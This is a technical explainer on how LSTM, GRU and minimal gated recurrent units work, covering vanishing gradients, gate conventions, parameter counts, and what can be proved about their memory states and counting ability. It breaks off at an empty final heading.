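# How LSTM, GRU and minimal gated units work, and how far their internal states can be read

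## How the three gated units work

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence, such as a sentence or a sound recording, one item at a time. After each item it updates a vector of numbers, the hidden state, and passes it to the next step. Anything the network retains about earlier items must be in the memory it carries forward. Gated recurrent networks add learned multipliers, or gates, that control how much old memory to keep at each step and how much new content to add. The long short-term memory (LSTM) has three gates, the gated recurrent unit (GRU) has two, and the minimal gated unit (MGU) has one. LSTMs and GRUs were used for much of the speech recognition and machine translation of the 2010s, before transformers, which compare the items of a sequence directly, took over most of that work.

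Gate values are easy to misread without the equations, because the three units use similar names for opposite things. They look unusually readable for parts of a neural network because each is a number between 0 and 1 with a definite job, and a statement like "this unit kept 90% of its memory" seems to need no further interpretation. It is much harder to tell whether the network as a whole is readable.

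### Why gradients vanish

The simplest recurrent network has no gates at all:

```
hₜ = tanh(W [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b)
```

Here xₜ is the input at step t, and [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] is the previous hidden state and the input joined end to end. W is a matrix of learned weights, and b is a vector of learned constants called biases. The function tanh maps each component to a value between −1 and 1. The network uses the same W and b at every step and recomputes the whole state each time.

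Training works by gradient descent: compute how the error would change if each weight changed a little, then move the weights in the direction that lowers it. Suppose the error occurs at step t and the relevant input arrived at step k. The gradient that connects them contains a product of t − k matrices, one for every step in between:

```
∂hₜ/∂hₖ = Jₜ Jₜ₋₁ … Jₖ₊₁        where Jⱼ = ∂hⱼ/∂hⱼ₋₁
```

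Each J is a Jacobian, a table of how strongly each component of the new state responds to each component of the old one. For a single unit, it is one number, the slope of tanh times the unit's weight on itself. If that number is 0.9 at every step, the gradient shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size after 100 steps, which is the vanishing gradient problem. If it is 1.1, the gradient grows almost 14,000-fold, which is the exploding gradient problem.

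Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave a general condition for vanishing gradients. Let γ be the steepest slope of the squashing function, which is 1 for tanh and 1/4 for the logistic sigmoid, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. If the norm of the recurrent weight matrix, a measure of its size, stays below 1/γ, every Jacobian shrinks what it multiplies, and the long-range part of the gradient goes to zero exponentially fast. They state the condition in terms of the matrix's largest eigenvalue, but their proof uses the norm, which can be larger. Gradients can explode only if the weights are above the threshold, but weights above it do not guarantee an explosion.

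Larger weights do not fix vanishing gradients. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997), which introduced the LSTM, points out that large weights push a sigmoid unit onto the flat part of its curve, where the slope falls faster than the weight grows. Raising the learning rate doesn't help either, because it scales the short-range and long-range signals equally and leaves their ratio unchanged.

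The same product also describes how well the network remembers earlier states. If ∂hₜ/∂hₖ is close to zero, a small change to the state at step k barely affects the state at step t. As Pascanu and colleagues observed, the network is then converging towards the same state from any nearby state, so small differences between earlier states are lost.

One of the 1997 experiments showed how short a gap an ungated network could learn to bridge in practice. The task had only two training sequences, identical except for their first and last symbols, and the network had to remember the first symbol to predict the last. With a gap of four steps, an ungated network trained by a standard gradient method succeeded in 78% of trials at its best learning rate. At ten steps it never succeeded, even after five million sequences. The LSTM solved the task at 100 steps in every trial, after 5,040 sequences on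 average.

Pascanu and colleagues proposed rescaling the gradient whenever it gets too large, which remedies exploding gradients with little extra computation. Vanishing gradients are harder to fix by adjusting the gradient because there is hardly any signal left to rescale, so the LSTM changes the network's architecture instead.

### The LSTM: three gates and a second memory

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber worked out what would keep an error signal constant as it travels back through a single unit's connection to itself. The slope of the unit's activation function times its self-weight must equal 1. A linear unit with a self-weight of 1.0 satisfies this and holds its value from step to step. They named it the constant error carrousel.

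A carrousel without gates is hard to use because the same incoming weight has to let in the inputs worth storing and block all the others, so it receives conflicting updates during training. The outgoing weight has a similar problem, since it must release the stored value at the right moment and otherwise keep it from disturbing the rest of the network. The 1997 design added an input gate to resolve the first conflict and an output gate to resolve the second. It did not always need both gates, and the LSTM in the two-sequence task above used only an input gate.

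The original LSTM had no forget gate. In today's notation, its memory followed the rule cₜ = cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ c̃ₜ, where c̃ is the new content, i is the input gate and ⊙ means multiplying two vectors component by component. The cell could remove stored content only by adding its negative. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber warned that if a cell's inputs were mostly positive or mostly negative, its value would drift until it reached the flat part of the output squashing function, where the gradient vanishes. Their remedy was to start training with the input gate nearly closed.

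That was enough for separate sequences with a reset in between. On a continuous stream it was not. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000), in *Learning to Forget*, showed that without resets the state could grow indefinitely and eventually make the network break down. They replaced the fixed self-weight of 1.0 with a learned multiplier, the forget gate, which they had first presented at a conference in 1999. The standard LSTM of today has all three gates, in the form that Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Minimal Gated Unit for Recurrent Neural Networks*, set out beside the GRU and their own MGU:

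```
fₜ = σ(W_f [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_f)         forget gate
iₜ = σ(W_i [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_i)         input gate
oₜ = σ(W_o [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_o)         output gate
c̃ₜ = tanh(W_c [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_c)      candidate
cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ c̃ₜ             new cell state
hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)                   new hidden state
```

σ is the logistic sigmoid, σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Every gate is a vector with one value per unit. The LSTM carries two vectors forward. The cell state c is the long-term memory, and the hidden state h goes to the output layer and into the next step's gates and candidate. The candidate is the content that the unit may write into memory at that step.

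For example, an LSTM unit might have an old cell state of 0.8, a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.2, a candidate of −0.5 and an output gate of 0.5.

1. The forget gate multiplies the old memory: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.
2. The input gate multiplies the candidate: 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.10.
3. The new cell state is the sum, 0.62.
4. The output gate multiplies the squashed cell state: 0.5 × tanh(0.62) ≈ 0.5 × 0.55 ≈ 0.28.

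So the cell holds 0.62 and the rest of the network receives 0.28. If the output gate had been 0, the rest of the network would have received 0, but the cell would still hold 0.62. Someone reading only an LSTM's hidden state can therefore miss a value that the cell is storing.

An LSTM's forget and input gates are independent, so both can be close to 1 at once. The cell then adds the new content to the old instead of replacing it. Over several steps its value can grow well beyond 1, which lets the cell work as a counter.

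On the direct path from one cell state to the next, the gradient is multiplied by the forget gate's value, f. With f = 1, the error passes through unchanged, as in the carrousel. With f = 0.99 at every step, about 0.37 of it remains after 100 steps, and with f = 0.9 only about 0.00003 remains, as in the ungated example. The forget gate gives the LSTM control over how much of its state it keeps, but the error is no longer guaranteed to pass through unchanged. An LSTM can still carry a gradient across many steps if training pushes the gate close enough to 1. *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) derives the Jacobians of several gated designs and shows that gates also alter the effective learning rate and the direction of the weight updates.

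The name "LSTM" covers several variants, which matters when comparing older results. *LSTM* (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2016) explains that the 1997 version let errors flow back through the cells but cut them off on the other recurrent paths, so it did not train on the exact gradient, as later versions do. *Learning Precise Timing with LSTM Recurrent Networks* (Gers, Schraudolph and Schmidhuber, 2002) added peephole connections, extra weights that feed the cell state straight into the gates, and its network learned to distinguish spikes 50 steps apart from spikes 49 steps apart. Greff and colleagues count peepholes as part of the standard LSTM, but Zhou and colleagues leave them out, as do the equations above.

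### The GRU: two gates and one memory

Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, wanted something simpler to compute than the LSTM for scoring English–French phrase pairs. Their unit, which soon became known as the GRU, drops the separate cell state and the output gate. They reported that gating was crucial, since an ordinary tanh unit gave them no meaningful result in preliminary experiments. In the form that most later papers use, the equations are:

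```
zₜ = σ(W_z [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_z)              update gate
rₜ = σ(W_r [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_r)              reset gate
h̃ₜ = tanh(W_h [rₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_h)      candidate
hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ            new hidden state
```

If the old state is 0.8, the update gate is 0.1 and the candidate is −0.5, the unit keeps 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and adds 0.1 × (−0.5) = −0.05, which gives a new state of 0.67.

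The LSTM example also kept 90%, but it wrote 20% of its candidate. In a GRU, the two shares always add up to 1, so a unit that keeps 90% must write 10%. The new value therefore always lies between the old value and the candidate. As a result, a GRU state that starts at 0 always stays between −1 and 1, and it cannot accumulate a running total as an LSTM cell can.

The reset gate multiplies the old state only in the calculation of the candidate and doesn't change the stored state. With r = 0 and z = 0.1, the candidate depends on the input alone, but the unit still keeps 90% of its old state. Cho and colleagues wrote that a reset gate near 0 forces the hidden state to ignore its past and start again from the current input, but this holds only when the update gate also lets the candidate through.

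Researchers disagree about which LSTM gate the GRU's reset gate resembles. Zhou and colleagues match it loosely with the input gate, while Greff and colleagues treat it as an output gate that acts only on the recurrent connections into the candidate. The second comparison seems closer to the mathematics. In an LSTM, the output gate at one step limits how much of the memory reaches the candidate at the next, and the reset gate does much the same within a single step. But the LSTM's output gate also hides memory from the output layer, whereas the GRU exposes its whole state at every step (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014, *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*).

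The equation above applies the reset gate before multiplying by the weight matrix, but the deep-learning library PyTorch applies it afterwards. PyTorch's documentation notes that this departs from the original paper, whereas Chung and colleagues describe the "after" order as the original one. Keras, another library, offers both orders. It attributes the "before" order to version 3 of the paper and the "after" order to the original version, which would explain the conflicting attributions.

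Chung and colleagues found in preliminary tests that the two orders performed equally well, but the reset values mean different things in each. In the "before" order, unit 7's reset value sets how much of that unit's old state enters the candidates of all units, whereas in the "after" order it sets how much of all units' old state enters unit 7's candidate. A plot of reset gates is therefore ambiguous unless its author states which order was used.

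### The MGU: one gate with two jobs

Zhou and colleagues took the reduction one step further in 2016. Earlier comparisons had disagreed about the output gate but agreed that the forget gate mattered most, so they kept a forget gate and nothing else. They did not present the MGU as a more accurate unit, though its accuracy came out close to the GRU's. They wanted fewer parameters and faster training, and they hoped that a minimal design would be easier to analyse, a task they left for later. Their unit is a GRU whose reset gate always equals its update gate:

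```
fₜ = σ(W_f [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_f)              forget gate
h̃ₜ = tanh(W_h [fₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_h)      candidate
hₜ = (1 − fₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + fₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ            new hidden state
```

In the second-to-last line, the single gate sets how much of the old state goes into the candidate. In the last line, the same gate sets how much of the old state the unit overwrites, so changing one amount changes the other.

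A single-unit network shows the effect. Let the old state be 0.8, the candidate's weight on that state be 1, and the contribution of the input and bias be −1. With f = 0.1, the candidate is tanh(0.08 − 1) ≈ −0.73, and the new state is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−0.73) ≈ 0.65. With f = 0.9, the candidate is tanh(0.72 − 1) ≈ −0.27, and the new state is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × (−0.27) ≈ −0.17. Raising f increased the candidate's share of the new state and also changed the candidate itself. In a GRU with a fixed reset gate, changing the update gate would not have changed the candidate.

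A GRU with z = 1 and r = 0 replaces its entire state with a candidate computed from the current input alone, which an MGU cannot do. When an MGU's gate is fully open on every unit (f = 1), it also replaces its entire state, but it computes the candidate from all of the old state, exactly as the ungated network described at the start does. When the gates differ from unit to unit, the candidates draw mostly on the units being overwritten. A unit that holds its memory (f near 0) contributes almost nothing to any unit's candidate, but it can still influence the next step through the gate, which always receives the full hidden state.

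The merger simplifies the MGU's equations but makes its gate harder to interpret in one respect. In a GRU, an open update gate means the unit is writing. An MGU's gate value alone doesn't show whether the gate opened to write to the unit or to make the unit's old value available for computing something else.

### The naming trap

The LSTM and the MGU both have a "forget gate", written f. A forget gate of 0.9 keeps 90% of the old memory in an LSTM but only 10% in an MGU. The name therefore fits only the MGU's gate, where a higher value means more forgetting.

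The GRU has the same problem within a single unit. In the original update by Cho and colleagues, z multiplies the old state and 1 − z multiplies the candidate. Chung and colleagues swapped the two weights later the same year. With the numbers used earlier (h = 0.8, z = 0.1, candidate −0.5), the original convention gives −0.37 and the later one gives 0.67.

| Unit | Multiplies the old memory | Multiplies the candidate | Memory kept when the gate is 0.9 |
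|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | f | i | 90% |
| GRU, original convention | z | 1 − z | 90% |
| GRU, later convention | 1 − z | z | 10% |
| MGU | 1 − f | f | 10% |

The two GRU conventions are mathematically equivalent. Since 1 − σ(a) = σ(−a), reversing the sign of the update gate's weights and bias converts one into the other. But copying trained weights from one to the other without the sign change would produce a network that forgets what it was trained to keep.

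Readers do confuse the two conventions. PyTorch follows the original one, and a user in a forum thread titled *Possible typo in the documentation for GRU* reported its equation as a mistake, citing Chung and colleagues as the correct version. Chung and colleagues are not quite consistent either. They explain that gradients survive in both units because errors pass back easily when the gate is "nearly saturated at 1", which is right for the LSTM's forget gate, but the GRU's update gate as they define it has to be near 0. Cho and colleagues expected units with long memories to have mostly active update gates, which is correct in their own notation but backwards in the later one.

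It is safest to ignore the gates' names and look for the retention factor, the number that multiplies the old memory. This is f in the LSTM, 1 − z in the GRU (by the later convention, used in the equations above) and 1 − f in the MGU. In all three, a higher retention factor means the unit keeps more of its old memory.

### Counting parameters

Every gate and every candidate has the same ingredients. For n units and m inputs, its weight matrix has n rows and n + m columns, and its bias vector has n entries. That makes n(n + m) + n parameters. The LSTM has four such blocks (three gates and a candidate), the GRU three and the MGU two:

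```
LSTM   4 × [n(n + m) + n]
GRU    3 × [n(n + m) + n]
MGU    2 × [n(n + m) + n]
```

With 100 units and one input, each block has 100 × 101 + 100 = 10,200 parameters, so the LSTM has 40,800, the GRU 30,600 and the MGU 20,400. Zhou and colleagues report the same figures for the GRU and the MGU on a task that feeds in images of handwritten digits one pixel at a time. When they fed in a row of 28 pixels at each step, the counts rose to 38,700 and 25,800, which also match the formula.

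Real implementations differ slightly from these counts. Peepholes add 3n parameters to the LSTM, or 300 in this example. According to a user in the thread *GRUcell is different in pytorch and tensorflow*, PyTorch's GRU has two bias vectors per block where one would be enough, which raises the count to 30,900. The 2014 GRU equations have no biases, which lowers it to 30,300.

A network with fewer parameters per unit can have more units for the same total number of parameters, so "the same size" can mean either equal numbers of units or equal numbers of parameters. When Chung and colleagues matched their music models at about 20,000 parameters each, the LSTM had 36 units, the GRU 46 and the ungated network 100.

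### Three senses of reading a state

Claims that someone has "read" the memory of a gated network can refer to at least three different achievements.

Decoding provides the weakest evidence. A researcher records the network's states and finds that they can be used to predict some property, such as whether the subject of a sentence was plural. This shows that the information is present in the states, but not that the network uses it.

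To say that a network uses a property is a stronger claim than to say that the property can be decoded from its state. It means that the state's encoding of the property affects the network's output. In an LSTM, a value can be decodable without being used. Suppose a cell stores a value while its output gate stays at 0, and the forget gate clears the cell before the output gate opens. The value could be decoded perfectly from the cell state while it was stored. But it never reached the hidden state, so in an LSTM without peepholes it never affected a gate, a candidate or a prediction. A network can also use information in a form that a simple decoder misses.

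The third sense is simulation. *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN* (Hou and Zhou, 2018) adopts machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton's idea that a model is interpretable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. A person can easily do this for a single gated unit, as the examples above show, but not for a whole layer. Even the one-gate MGU with 100 units and one input needs 20,200 multiplications by weights at each step, or about 2.6 million for a sequence of 128 items. Removing gates reduces the number but still leaves far too many for a person to follow. Hou and Zhou therefore extract a finite state automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a transition for each symbol it reads, and have people step through that instead.

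Hou and Zhou hold that someone who can simulate a model can also understand the cause of its decisions. This is plausible for an automaton with a few states, but it seems too strong for the raw equations, because a person could work through the LSTM example above without a mistake and have no idea what the 0.62 in the cell stands for.

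## What can be proved about the memory states

We can prove from the gate equations how long a stored number can last and how large it can grow, but not what it stands for. Some of these results hold for every possible set of weights.

### Half-lives

Suppose a unit's retention factor stays at r for k steps. The fraction of the old value that remains is rᵏ, so the time it takes to lose half of it is

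```
half-life = ln(1/2) / ln(r)
```

| Retention factor | Half-life in steps | Sigmoid input that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 7 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | about 69 | 4.6 |
| 0.999 | about 693 | 6.9 |

The last column applies to the LSTM's forget gate. The sign is reversed in the GRU and the MGU, because their retention factor is 1 minus the gate.

Researchers often call a gate saturated when its value is close to 0 or 1, usually below 0.1 or above 0.9. Both 0.99 and 0.999 count as saturated and would look the same on a plot from 0 to 1, but a memory lasts ten times as long at 0.999 as at 0.99.

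Real gates change at every step, so the fraction of an old value that remains is the product of the retention factors. The same average can give very different products. Ten steps at 0.9 leave 35% of the old value, whereas nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.09, which also average 0.9, leave only 8%. The half-life also applies only when the rest of the network doesn't alter the value. A network can copy a fading value into its candidate and write it back, so information may outlast the half-life of the unit that first held it.

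### Deriving a gate from stretched time

A network that can recognize fast speech should ideally recognize slow speech too, but ungated networks handle changes of speed badly. Tallec and Ollivier (2018) point out in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?* that inserting a few blanks between the items of a sequence can make a task impossible for an ungated network to learn. They derived gates from the requirement that a network handle such changes.

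1. Treat the ungated network as an approximation to a continuous process, in which the state h keeps moving towards the candidate: dh/dt = tanh(W [h, x] + b) − h. Taking one step of length 1 gives back the ordinary ungated update.
2. Let the input arrive at a fraction α of its original speed. To respond as before, only more slowly, the process must also run at speed α, so the whole right-hand side gets multiplied by α.
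3. A step of length 1 now keeps 1 − α of the old state and adds α times the candidate. This is a "leaky" network, with a constant retention factor.
4. If the speed varies, the constant α has to become a changing number gₜ. The network isn't told the speed, so it must learn to estimate gₜ from what it has read.

```
hₜ = (1 − gₜ) hₜ₋₁ + gₜ tanh(W [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b)
```

This is the GRU's update without the reset gate. gₜ must be positive because time only moves forward, and the step-by-step approximation works only if gₜ is not much above 1. A sigmoid meets both requirements because its output is always between 0 and 1.

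In this derivation, the gate is the network's estimate of how fast time is passing. Tallec and Ollivier call 1/g the forgetting time. When g = 0.01, the forgetting time is 100 steps, somewhat longer than the half-life of 69 steps.

The argument accounts for only part of the gated units. It produces no output gate, and it ties the amount written to the amount forgotten, which the LSTM does not do. It explains why the MGU's gate mixes the old state with the candidate, but not why the same gate also scales the old state inside the candidate. The argument first yields a single gate for the whole network. Tallec and Ollivier then give each unit its own gate because a signal may contain several time scales, and *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* takes the same step.

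The robustness also holds in only one direction. If events speed up so much that some fall between two time steps, the network never receives them, as *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) explains, and the gates cannot recover them.

Tallec and Ollivier tested the idea on a task that is trivial at normal speed, outputting the previous character of a random sequence. They made it harder by repeating characters. When every character was repeated the same number of times, leaky networks with 64 units solved the task perfectly. When the number of repeats varied at random, the leaky networks no longer solved it perfectly, but networks with one gate per unit still did. After training on up to 50 repeats, the gated networks' accuracy fell to around 75% at about 500 repeats.

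The theory also suggests starting values for the gates' biases. For memories lasting up to T steps, each LSTM forget bias starts at the logarithm of a random number between 1 and T − 1, and the matching input gate bias starts at the negative of that value. The common practice of setting the forget bias to 1 gives a retention factor of about 0.73 when the gate's other inputs are zero, and so a half-life of just over two steps. On a task that required adding two marked numbers in a sequence of 750, Tallec and Ollivier's LSTMs learned seven times faster with the new biases. The new biases hardly improved prediction of the next character in Wikipedia text (1.37 against 1.38 on a compression measure), presumably because most of the useful clues are in the nearby text.

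### Moving a trained LSTM to another time scale

If gates measure the speed of time, it should be possible to retune a trained network to a slower or faster process by adjusting only its gates. Hirschi (2026) tries this in the doctoral thesis *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning*, using the moisture of dead wood, which matters for predicting wildfires.

Thick sticks dry more slowly than thin ones. In the simplest model, the moisture m follows

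```
mₜ = a mₜ₋₁ + (1 − a) Eₜ
```

where E is the moisture level that the current weather would eventually produce. The retention factor a is 0.37 per hour for sticks with a response time of 1 hour, 0.905 for 10 hours and 0.99 for 100 hours. Making the process s times faster raises a to the power s, so 0.905 becomes 0.905¹⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Hirschi proves that a single LSTM unit can follow this equation as closely as desired over any finite sequence. The construction holds the forget gate at a, the input gate at 1 − a and the output gate very near 1, and it replaces both tanh functions with straight lines. Changing the forget and input gate biases is then enough to change the unit's response time.

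The practical test used an ordinary LSTM layer with 64 units, trained on about 65 million readings from 10-hour sticks. To adapt it, Hirschi fitted two numbers to field data from Oklahoma, one added to every forget bias and one to every input bias. This changed 128 of the network's 21,825 parameters. The table compares the result with retraining all of the 10-hour network's parameters on the Oklahoma data, and with Hirschi's "no transfer" baseline, which uses nothing the network learned from the 10-hour sticks. Errors are root-mean-square, in percentage points of moisture, averaged over 100 training runs.

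| Sticks | No transfer | Two bias shifts | All parameters retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-hour, all readings | 6.31 | 10.29 | 5.31 |
| 1-hour, moisture up to 30% | 3.60 | 3.35 | 3.59 |
| 100-hour | 2.60 | 2.38 | 1.75 |
| 1,000-hour | 2.16 | 2.22 | 2.13 |

Hirschi describes the method's accuracy as comparable to that of established techniques. That is fair for the drier 1-hour sticks, but it means little for the 1,000-hour sticks, where the baseline without any transfer did just as well. On the full set of 1-hour readings, the bias shifts did worse than every alternative Hirschi tried. The thesis attributes this mainly to the original sensors, whose readings seem to top out below 28% after rain, a problem that adjusting two numbers could not correct.

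The trained network also doesn't look much like the one in the proof. A unit built to the proof's recipe for 10-hour sticks would have a forget bias of 2.25 and an input bias of −2.25, but the trained biases averaged 1.14 and 0.11. Biases are only part of what goes into a gate, so the gates themselves may be closer to the recipe than the biases are. The proof doesn't imply that training would find that recipe, and Hirschi warns that an arbitrary trained LSTM may not respond to the shifts as the theory predicts.

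### Why a GRU state stays between −1 and 1

The proof needs only the last two lines of the GRU's equations.

1. The candidate h̃ comes out of a tanh, so it lies strictly between −1 and 1.
2. The update gate z comes out of a sigmoid, so it lies strictly between 0 and 1.
3. Suppose the old state also lies between −1 and 1, as it does at the start, when it is 0.
4. The new state is (1 − z) times the old state plus z times the candidate. Its size is therefore at most (1 − z)|hₜ₋₁| + z|h̃ₜ|, which is less than (1 − z) + z = 1.
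5. So the new state lies between −1 and 1 as well, and the same reasoning applies at the next step and every step after it.

This holds for any values of the weights, inputs and reset gate, so training cannot push a GRU's state out of the range. The MGU's last line has the same form, with f in place of z, so the same proof applies.

Step 4 fails for the LSTM because its two multipliers, f and i, need not add up to 1. If both are 1 and the candidate is 1, the cell gains 1 at every step and reaches n after n steps. This requires a forget gate of exactly 1. With f held at 0.99 and additions no larger than 1, the cell cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Mathematically, a sigmoid is always below 1, but in the 32-bit arithmetic that most networks use, it rounds to exactly 1 once its input passes about 17.

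### How an LSTM counts

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, turned this difference into a difference in what the units can compute. Their test case was the language aⁿbⁿ, which consists of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. To recognise it, a network has to count the a's and then check the b's against that count. One LSTM cell can do the counting with these settings:

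| Operation | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Subtract 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Keep the count | 1 | 0 | any |
| Reset to 0 | 0 | 0 | any |

If each a adds 1 to the cell and each b subtracts 1, the cell takes the values 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 on the string aaabbb. The final 0 shows that the string has as many a's as b's. Other units need to check that no a follows a b, which requires no counting.

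The count is much harder to read from the hidden state than from the cell state c. When the output gate is open, the hidden state is tanh(c), which is 0 when the count is 0 but almost exactly 1 for both 10 and 11. Testing for zero is therefore easy, but Weiss and colleagues note that comparing two counters through the tanh is unreliable. Peephole connections avoid the problem because they pass the cell state to the gates without applying the tanh.

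Every setting in the table is at one end of its range. A network can keep a gate there by having large weights, and small errors in those weights make little difference. A GRU would have to count inside the range from −1 to 1, for example in steps of 0.001. Its candidate would have to be slightly above the old state each time, and its gates would need exact intermediate values. Weiss and colleagues argue that such a solution is much harder to find and keep during training.

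If the LSTM's gates are coupled so that i always equals 1 − f, the cell can no longer count by adding 1. Adding 1 requires f and i to both be 1, which the coupling makes impossible, and the cell state becomes an average of bounded numbers, as in a GRU. The same proof shows that an MGU unit cannot count in this way either.

To see whether training would produce the counter, Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU with 10 units each on aⁿbⁿ with n up to 100. The LSTM answered correctly up to n = 256. Beyond that it rejected correct strings and accepted ones with an extra b, because its gates were not fully saturated. If each a added 0.99 and each b subtracted 0.98, for instance, the count would end at 0.01n instead of 0, and for large n an extra b would bring it closer to zero.

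The GRU made errors within its training range. From n = 39 it accepted strings with one extra b, and from n = 98 it also accepted strings with two. On 1,000 test strings whose letter counts matched or nearly matched, with n up to 200, the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87.0%. On the language aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which requires two counters, the LSTM scored 98.6% and the GRU 86.9%.

The result also holds for strings where the count goes up and down many times. Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, trained networks with three units on balanced parentheses and repeated the experiment ten times. On strings longer than any in training, median accuracy was 100% for the LSTMs, 84.38% for the GRUs and 7.19% for ungated networks, and a single LSTM unit was enough for the task.

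### How many states the memory can have

The bound on the GRU's state does not by itself rule out counting. About two billion 32-bit numbers lie between −1 and 1, and a network could in principle use each for a different count. With unlimited precision, that range can hold any amount of information, and a well-known proof from the 1990s relies on this to show that even ungated networks can simulate any computer. Weiss and colleagues calculate that, at 32-bit precision, the construction in that proof can store only about 15 zeros.

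Results about GRUs depend just as much on precision. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (Korsky and Berwick, 2019) shows that a GRU with finite precision is exactly as powerful as a finite state automaton. With infinite precision, infinitely large weights and a non-standard output function, it is at least as powerful as a pushdown automaton, which also has an unlimited stack for storing symbols.

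Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, removes the dependence on fine decimal places by assuming fully saturated gates. Merrill multiplies all the weights by a number N and lets N grow without limit, which sends the gates to 0 or 1 and the candidates to −1 or 1. The state complexity is then the number of different values the memory can take after n steps.

A saturated GRU unit either keeps its old value or replaces it with −1 or 1. Starting from 0, it can therefore never have any value but −1, 0 or 1. A saturated LSTM cell keeps or erases its old value and then adds −1, 0 or 1, so after n steps it can hold any whole number from −n to n. For k units:

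```
GRU    at most 3ᵏ states, however long the input
LSTM   at most (2n + 1)ᵏ states after n steps
```

So a saturated GRU has a fixed number of states, and Merrill proves that it can recognise exactly the languages that finite state automata can. A saturated LSTM can recognise more, because its number of states grows with the length of the input. Merrill does not discuss the MGU, but the same reasoning applies. Its units also keep their old value or take on −1 or 1, and with its gate fully open it becomes an ungated network, which Merrill shows can imitate any finite state automaton. A saturated MGU can therefore recognise the same languages as a saturated GRU despite having one gate fewer, though it may need more units or be harder to train.

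The LSTM's memory is also limited. With 10 cells and 100 steps, it has at most 201¹⁰ states, or about 10²³. There are about 10³⁰ different strings of 100 zeros and ones, which means that many of them must share a cell state, and the network cannot reproduce them all from memory. Adding cells only raises the string length n at which this must happen, because the number of strings, 2ⁿ, eventually exceeds any fixed power of n.

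Nested brackets of two types, such as ([]), raise the same difficulty. A network has to remember the order in which the brackets opened, and the number of possible orders doubles with each level of nesting. Suzgun and colleagues found that none of the network types they tested learned this task. The LSTMs' median accuracy on the longer test strings was 0.20%. This failure is consistent with the theory, but those networks had only four units, so the experiment is weak evidence about larger ones.

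### Gates that ignore the previous state

Some newer designs, including the minGRU and minLSTM, compute their gates and candidates from the current input alone, without the previous hidden state, which makes training faster. The memory of a single unit then follows

```
hₜ = a(xₜ) hₜ₋₁ + b(xₜ)        with a between 0 and 1
```

This restriction makes some kinds of state tracking impossible. One example is parity, which means reading zeros and ones and reporting after each whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. On a run of ones, the answer must alternate at every step, but a and b stay constant, so the state moves steadily towards a single value. With a = b = 0.5, for instance, it goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on towards 1. Eventually successive states are too close together for the output layer to distinguish odd from even. Adding layers doesn't help, because once the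 first layer has settled, the second receives an almost constant input and settles too.

A GRU can solve the parity task with one unit, because its candidate can depend on the old state. The unit starts at 0.995, with the reset gate open. When it reads a 0, the update gate is 0 and the state doesn't change. When it reads a 1, the update gate is 1 and the state becomes the candidate, tanh(−3h), so each 1 flips the state between 0.995 and −0.995. The sign of the state therefore gives the parity.

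In *On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs*, Lizaire, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues (2026) prove a related limit for networks that update their memory linearly and apply nonlinear functions only between layers. Such networks cannot solve some state-tracking tasks, however many layers they have, but a single layer that multiplies its state by its input can. A layer could track parity by multiplying its state by −1 each time the input is 1. A gate that depends on the input also multiplies the state, but only by a number between 0 and 1, so it can shrink the state but not reverse its sign.

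### When an MGU must forget

Some proofs give results that depend on the weights, and so can differ between trained networks. *Stability properties of Minimal Gated Unit neural networks* (2026) compares two runs of the same MGU layer, with different starting states and different inputs, and bounds how far apart their memory states can be. The proof relies partly on the fact that the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so a difference in the sigmoid's input changes the gate's value by at most a quarter as much.

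A single unit with a constant gate f shows why the runs can converge. Let both runs receive the same inputs, and let w be the candidate's weight on the old state. If the two states differ by d, the part carried over directly differs by (1 − f)d. The candidates differ by at most f|w|d, and the gate multiplies that by f again. So the new difference is at most

```
(1 − f + f²|w|) × d
```

With f = 0.1 and w = 1, the difference shrinks to at most 91% of its previous size at each step, so less than 0.01% of it is left after 100 steps. The difference is guaranteed to shrink whenever |w| is below 1/f, which is 10 here. When the gate depends on the state, the calculation has more terms, which the limit on the sigmoid's slope helps to bound.

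This kind of convergence is useful in a model of a physical process because the effects of a wrong initial guess die out. But it also means that a trained unit that satisfies the condition will eventually lose whatever it stored. To store a yes or no indefinitely, a unit needs two states that stay apart while it receives the same inputs, and here any two states come together.

### Trained networks outside the assumptions

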